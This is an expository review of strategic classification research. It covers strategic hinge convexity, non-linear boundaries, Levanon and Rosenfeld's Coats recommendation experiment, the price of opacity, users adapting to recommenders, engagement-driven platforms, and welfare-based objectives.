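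Training against purely adversarial users is therefore a convex problem. With standard users, the non-convex terms come from people whose label is +1. With noisy labels, they come from users who guess their label correctly. These users make up a share of 1 − ε, so most terms are non-convex when users are well informed.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity for standard users by adding a penalty λu‖w‖\* to the average loss. They prove that this works when λ is at least the share of users with label +1, because the penalty then cancels the length that those users' terms subtract. A penalty on ordinary length also works but may need to be much stronger. By their proof, if one feature is ten times easier to change than the others, the required λ is ten times larger. The squared penalty λ‖w‖² in the original paper can't guarantee convexity at any strength, since it is too flat near w = 0.

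The same algebra applies to noisy labels, where λ has to be at least 1 − ε. At λ = 1 − ε, the loss of a user who guesses correctly, plus her share of the penalty, is max{2‖w‖, 1 − y(w·x)}. This is never lower than the ordinary hinge loss on her original features, so the penalty cancels the reduction in loss that the strategic hinge allowed for her ability to move. The resulting classifier can still be good, and in the example with four users, training again gives a cutoff of 0.

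### Beyond linear classifiers

The strategic hinge can correct every score by the same 2‖w‖ because moving straight toward a linear boundary changes the score at the same rate everywhere. With a curved boundary, users move in different directions, and their responses change the boundary's shape.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, work out how users' responses change the shape of the decision boundary when everyone wants +1. Suppose users will move up to 2 units. If the classifier gives +1 inside a disc of radius 1, everyone within 3 units of its centre can get +1. No classifier can give +1 only to users who start within a disc of radius 1.8, because users can reach any +1 point from up to 2 units away. A disc of −1 predictions shrinks from radius 5 to radius 3, and one with a radius below 2 disappears. Neural networks can normally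 approximate almost any boundary, but they lose this ability when users respond. In the most extreme cases the paper constructs, a flexible classifier would make no errors if nobody responded, but when users respond it can do no better than giving everyone the most common label.

These limits arise because everyone wants the same prediction. In one construction, every user with label +1 has a close neighbour with label −1 on each side. If the three users in such a group knew their labels and wanted predictions that matched them, even a single cutoff among them could classify all three correctly, since each could move to the side she wanted.

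In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) present a method to train neural networks for users who want +1. They treat each user's response as a search for the lowest-cost x' that gets +1 at a cost below 2, and approximate the solution with gradient steps. If the x' they find fails either condition, the user does not move. The method then estimates how a change in the network's weights affects the loss, both directly and through users' responses. The resulting networks were more accurate on responding users across several common datasets.

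This approach still computes the loss on changed features, so its gradient could be flat, as with the naive hinge. For a user who stops exactly on the boundary, the direct and indirect effects should cancel. Geary and colleagues also consider a version that ignores the indirect effect, which avoids the cancellation but no longer follows the true gradient. Adapting either version to users who want correct predictions would mean searching for the lowest-cost x' that gets each user the label she believes is correct.

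## Whether users' cooperation helps in practice

In their last experiment, Levanon and Rosenfeld replace artificial clusters with a more realistic setting. A shopping site predicts whether a user will like a coat, and users edit their profiles to get better predictions.

### The recommendation experiment

The Coats Shopping dataset contains 290 users and 300 coats. Each user rated 40 coats, and Levanon and Rosenfeld converted the ratings to +1 (liked) or −1 (not liked). A user's features x describe her fashion preferences, and a coat's features a describe properties such as type and colour.

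The classifier is *bilinear*, meaning it predicts the sign of a·Wx, where W is a matrix of weights learned from all the training users. Wx is a list of weights on the coats' features, so each user in effect has her own linear classifier. When she changes x, she changes that classifier for every coat at once.

This is the previous-experience setting, in which users adjust their profiles to fit n items they have already tried. Finding the best profile exactly is hard, so the simulated users minimise a smoother loss. With the squared loss, a user chooses the x' that minimises

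**(1/n) · Σ (aⱼ·Wx' − yⱼ)² + ½‖x' − x‖²**

The first part measures how badly the scores fit the coats she has tried, and the second is the cost of moving away from her original profile. (The main text has a minus sign before the cost, which would reward users for moving. The appendix has the correct sign.)

Suppose a profile is a single number, W is 1, and a user has tried one coat, with a = 1, and liked it. Her best choice is x' = (2 + x)/3. If she starts at −0.2, the classifier wrongly predicts that she dislikes the coat, and she moves to 0.6, which corrects the prediction. If she starts at 3, the prediction is already right, but she still moves to about 1.67, because the squared loss penalises scores above 1 as well as below it.

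The squared loss also makes training tractable. Computing the strategic hinge requires the nearest profile that would lead to the opposite prediction, which is usually hard to find. Under the squared loss, a user's response is always a matrix times x plus a vector, both with explicit formulas, so another explicit formula can give a good approximation of that nearest profile. As printed, this step subtracts the vector where it should add it. If the code has the same error, the results come from a different loss than the one the paper defines.

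Levanon and Rosenfeld always trained the system as if users minimised the squared loss, then tested it on users who minimised the squared, hinge or logistic loss. Even when each user had tried only four coats, training with the strategic hinge gave higher accuracy than training with the ordinary hinge for all three types of user. For squared-loss users, the gain was 5.7% at n = 12 and 6.4% at n = 24. For the other two types, it reached 3.8% at n = 12 and then levelled off. Users' responses even helped the ordinary classifier, whose training ignored them.

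The experiment uses real ratings but simulates the changes users make to their profiles to get better predictions. The results show that a system can benefit from these changes if people make them roughly as the formula assumes.

The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from the strategic hinge, because they compare it with a classifier that ignores users' responses rather than with the naive hinge, which also anticipates them. Squared-loss users don't stop at the decision boundary, so the zero-margin problem that motivates the strategic hinge may hardly arise here.

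Users may not need to do this work themselves. A site that already records what its customers bought and liked can use the same formula to adjust their profiles for them. Customers' own edits add information only when they know something the site doesn't, such as which coats they liked from other shops. The experiment doesn't compare profile editing with giving the system the ratings directly.

### Whether the system should be open

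Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that when incentives align, a system should tell users clearly how it makes predictions, so that their changes are as effective as possible. In the Coats experiment, both sides did best when users minimised the squared loss, as the system assumed. Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that the system should disclose its loss and that users should adopt it.

Real shoppers are unlikely to minimise a squared loss, even if a site tells them to. The experiment varies only the users' side, so it doesn't test the obvious alternative of having the system learn how people edit their profiles and train for those edits.

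Revealing the classifier to users can also reduce error when they all want the positive prediction. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the classifier's error when users have to estimate it minus its error when they know it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with first showing that this price can be positive.

In the earlier bank example, a small mistake by users can cause a large one for the system. The bank sets a cutoff of 12, expecting good applicants between 10 and 12 to move up to it. Suppose it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants estimate it at 11.9. Everyone who starts between 9.9 and 11.9 then moves to 11.9 and is rejected. The estimate is off by only 0.1, but the bank now turns down every good applicant who started below 12. Ghalme and colleagues use the term *enlargement set* for the people whose outcome changes because the classifier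 is secret, and prove that all of them would have received a positive prediction under an open classifier.

The price of opacity can also be negative. If the bank ignores gaming and sets its cutoff at 10, disclosing it lets applicants between 8 and 10 get loans they won't repay. If the cutoff is secret and they guess 9.9, they fall short and the bank makes no errors. Secrecy helps here only because the bank chose a poor cutoff and the applicants happened to guess too low.

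Systems that repeatedly update their classifier face a similar choice. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies users who see only past classifiers, as when universities publish earlier admission cutoffs. Users respond to a weighted average of these, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the system's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different starting points from which users can reach the same features. These bounds apply to systems that don't randomise, and assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if users responded to it. They show that secrecy can greatly increase mistakes, but they don't show that it usually does.

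The case for openness doesn't depend on aligned incentives, although alignment adds another reason for it. A bank gains from openness because it can predict what applicants will do and set its cutoff accordingly. A system with cooperative users also gains from the information in their responses, but only if users are well informed. If too many of them guess their labels wrong, the system does better without their responses.

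### Whether people adapt in order to be understood

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust their behaviour to a recommendation algorithm. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half of the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what people in general like.

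Participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Between the sessions, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The songs were random in both sessions, so participants' earlier behaviour couldn't affect what they heard next.

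Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds.

Some participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, since people told about listening time used likes and dislikes less than people told nothing, though their instructions mentioned neither button. If people use information about the algorithm to get better recommendations, as Cen and colleagues propose, it should affect them more when they expect recommendations. They found no strong evidence of this, which they describe as surprising. Habit may explain part of the effect, because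 people who often use music services may react to such information even when they have nothing to gain.

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. They used ChatGPT to classify the answers, which put 47% of participants as clearly adapting their behaviour to influence future recommendations, 28% as not doing so, and 25% as giving unclear answers. These are rough averages over ten sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

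Participants' answers only partly support the cooperative view. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Another gives misleading likes and dislikes on YouTube to be unpredictable and get more variety. Both want better recommendations, but only the first is trying to help the algorithm learn their taste. Others use private browsing so that a passing interest doesn't affect what they see later.

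The thumbs-up for a hated song is also a problem for Levanon and Rosenfeld's training method. In the previous-experience setting, the method assumes that users' recorded ratings of past items are true and that users adjust only their profiles. If people also choose their ratings to influence future recommendations, a site that trains on those ratings will misjudge what they like.

Since the songs were random, the experiment can't show whether people who adapt get better recommendations. Cen and colleagues leave this question for future work. They also distinguish their participants, who try to influence later recommendations over repeated interactions, from Levanon and Rosenfeld's users, who respond once to a fixed classifier.

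### Whether platforms want accuracy

Cooperation also depends on the system's goal. Levanon and Rosenfeld assume that the goal is to predict correctly what users like, but a company running a platform may care more about how long users stay. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Haifeng Xu warn that platforms competing for users' attention can increase their share by driving excessive use, without offering anything more valuable.

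Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models what it takes for a user to steer a platform that maximises engagement. The user decides rationally whether to start watching something, but impulse determines how long she continues. More tempting content holds her for longer, but other content is worth more to her.

Suppose a user watches tempting videos for 30 minutes on average once she starts, and more valuable ones for 10. If she always accepts the valuable ones, an algorithm that maximises viewing time does better by recommending them only if she accepts fewer than one in three of the tempting ones. Each time she refuses a video, she gives up whatever she would have got out of it, and she gets better recommendations only later. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm in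 effect steers her towards its own objective.

A signal that takes a little effort to send can make it much easier for users to steer the algorithm. For example, a button that only registers disinterest lets a user reveal her preferences without giving up the video. Like the Coats experiment, Shirali's model assumes how users behave without testing it. It also reverses the order of strategic classification, since users first commit to a way of behaving and the algorithm then responds.

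The noisy-label model can represent the same conflict if ε is the rate at which the label a user wants differs from the one the system counts as correct. The error formula still applies because it depends only on that rate, not on whether users guess wrong. For example, users might know exactly what they like, while the platform counts as correct whatever keeps them watching. If the two labels differ at random for 40% of users in the four-cluster example, users' responses make the platform less accurate by its own standard, which gives it a reason to keep its classifier secret even though its users are perfectly informed.

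### Misjudging what change costs people

A system designed for accuracy still has to predict how far people will go to change their features. Levanon and Rosenfeld chose the cost function in the Coats experiment rather than estimating it from people's behaviour.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show how much a wrong cost function can matter when everyone wants +1. In their Theorem 3.2, the two labels are equally common, and the features for each follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The system moves its boundary to offset the movement it expects from users. If the centre of each class is 2 standard deviations from the ideal boundary, and the system misjudges movement by m standard deviations, then

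**error = 1 − ½ · [Φ(2 − m) + Φ(2 + m)]**

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Misjudged movement, m | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |

The harm falls mostly on one class, with the system misclassifying about 16% of it and 0.1% of the other at m = 1. If the system overestimates how far users will move, it sets the threshold too high and rejects people who deserve approval.

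Results can be worse on less favorable data. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (Theorem 3.1) show that if the system is even slightly wrong about the relative cost of moving in different directions, there are data on which every classifier that makes no errors under the assumed cost does no better than a coin flip under the true one. They recommend training against the worst case in a set of plausible costs instead of relying on one estimate.

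These theorems don't cover users who want correct predictions, and misjudging how far such users are willing to move may do less harm. Suppose the data come from the same two normal distributions, but all users know their labels and want predictions that match them. Users on the wrong side cross the boundary in both directions, so the best boundary stays in the middle however far they are willing to move. A system that overestimates this distance still chooses the best classifier, though users' moves correct fewer errors than predicted. This depends on the data being symmetric and on users being right about their labels.

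### From accuracy to welfare

In later work, Rosenfeld keeps the idea of cooperation but puts less weight on accuracy as the goal. In the 2024 tutorial, Rosenfeld asked whether learning can coordinate cooperation, and listed "potential for cooperation" as one of several narratives about the field, alongside "users game system" and "system exploits users". Rosenfeld also described the field's experiments as semi-synthetic, and included estimating costs and measuring welfare among the open problems for real applications.

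Rosenfeld and Xu are more critical in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. They include the 2022 paper among works that aim to support cooperation, but object that such works typically treat benefits to users as a consequence of accuracy. They propose instead choosing classifiers by a weighted average of users' utilities, with weights that express a policy, such as giving priority to people on low incomes.

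Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. A model trained to maximise accuracy ignores how much each student would gain from passing, and some of the students it selects may decline to take part. Rosenfeld and Xu also argue that when a platform pursues profit, someone, such as a government or the platform's own management, has to align its incentives with society's preferences.

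Sadi and colleagues cite the 2022 paper's aligned incentives as one of several cases in which untruthful behaviour can improve accuracy. But their work on accuracy auctions also shows why users who share the system's goal can still have conflicting interests. Suppose one classifier is right only for two users who each value a correct prediction at 1, and another is right only for a third user, who values it at 5. The first is more accurate, but the second gives users more total value. All three users want correct predictions, but they disagree about which classifier the system should choose. Levanon and Rosenfeld's users never face this conflict, because they act only after the system has chosen a classifier.
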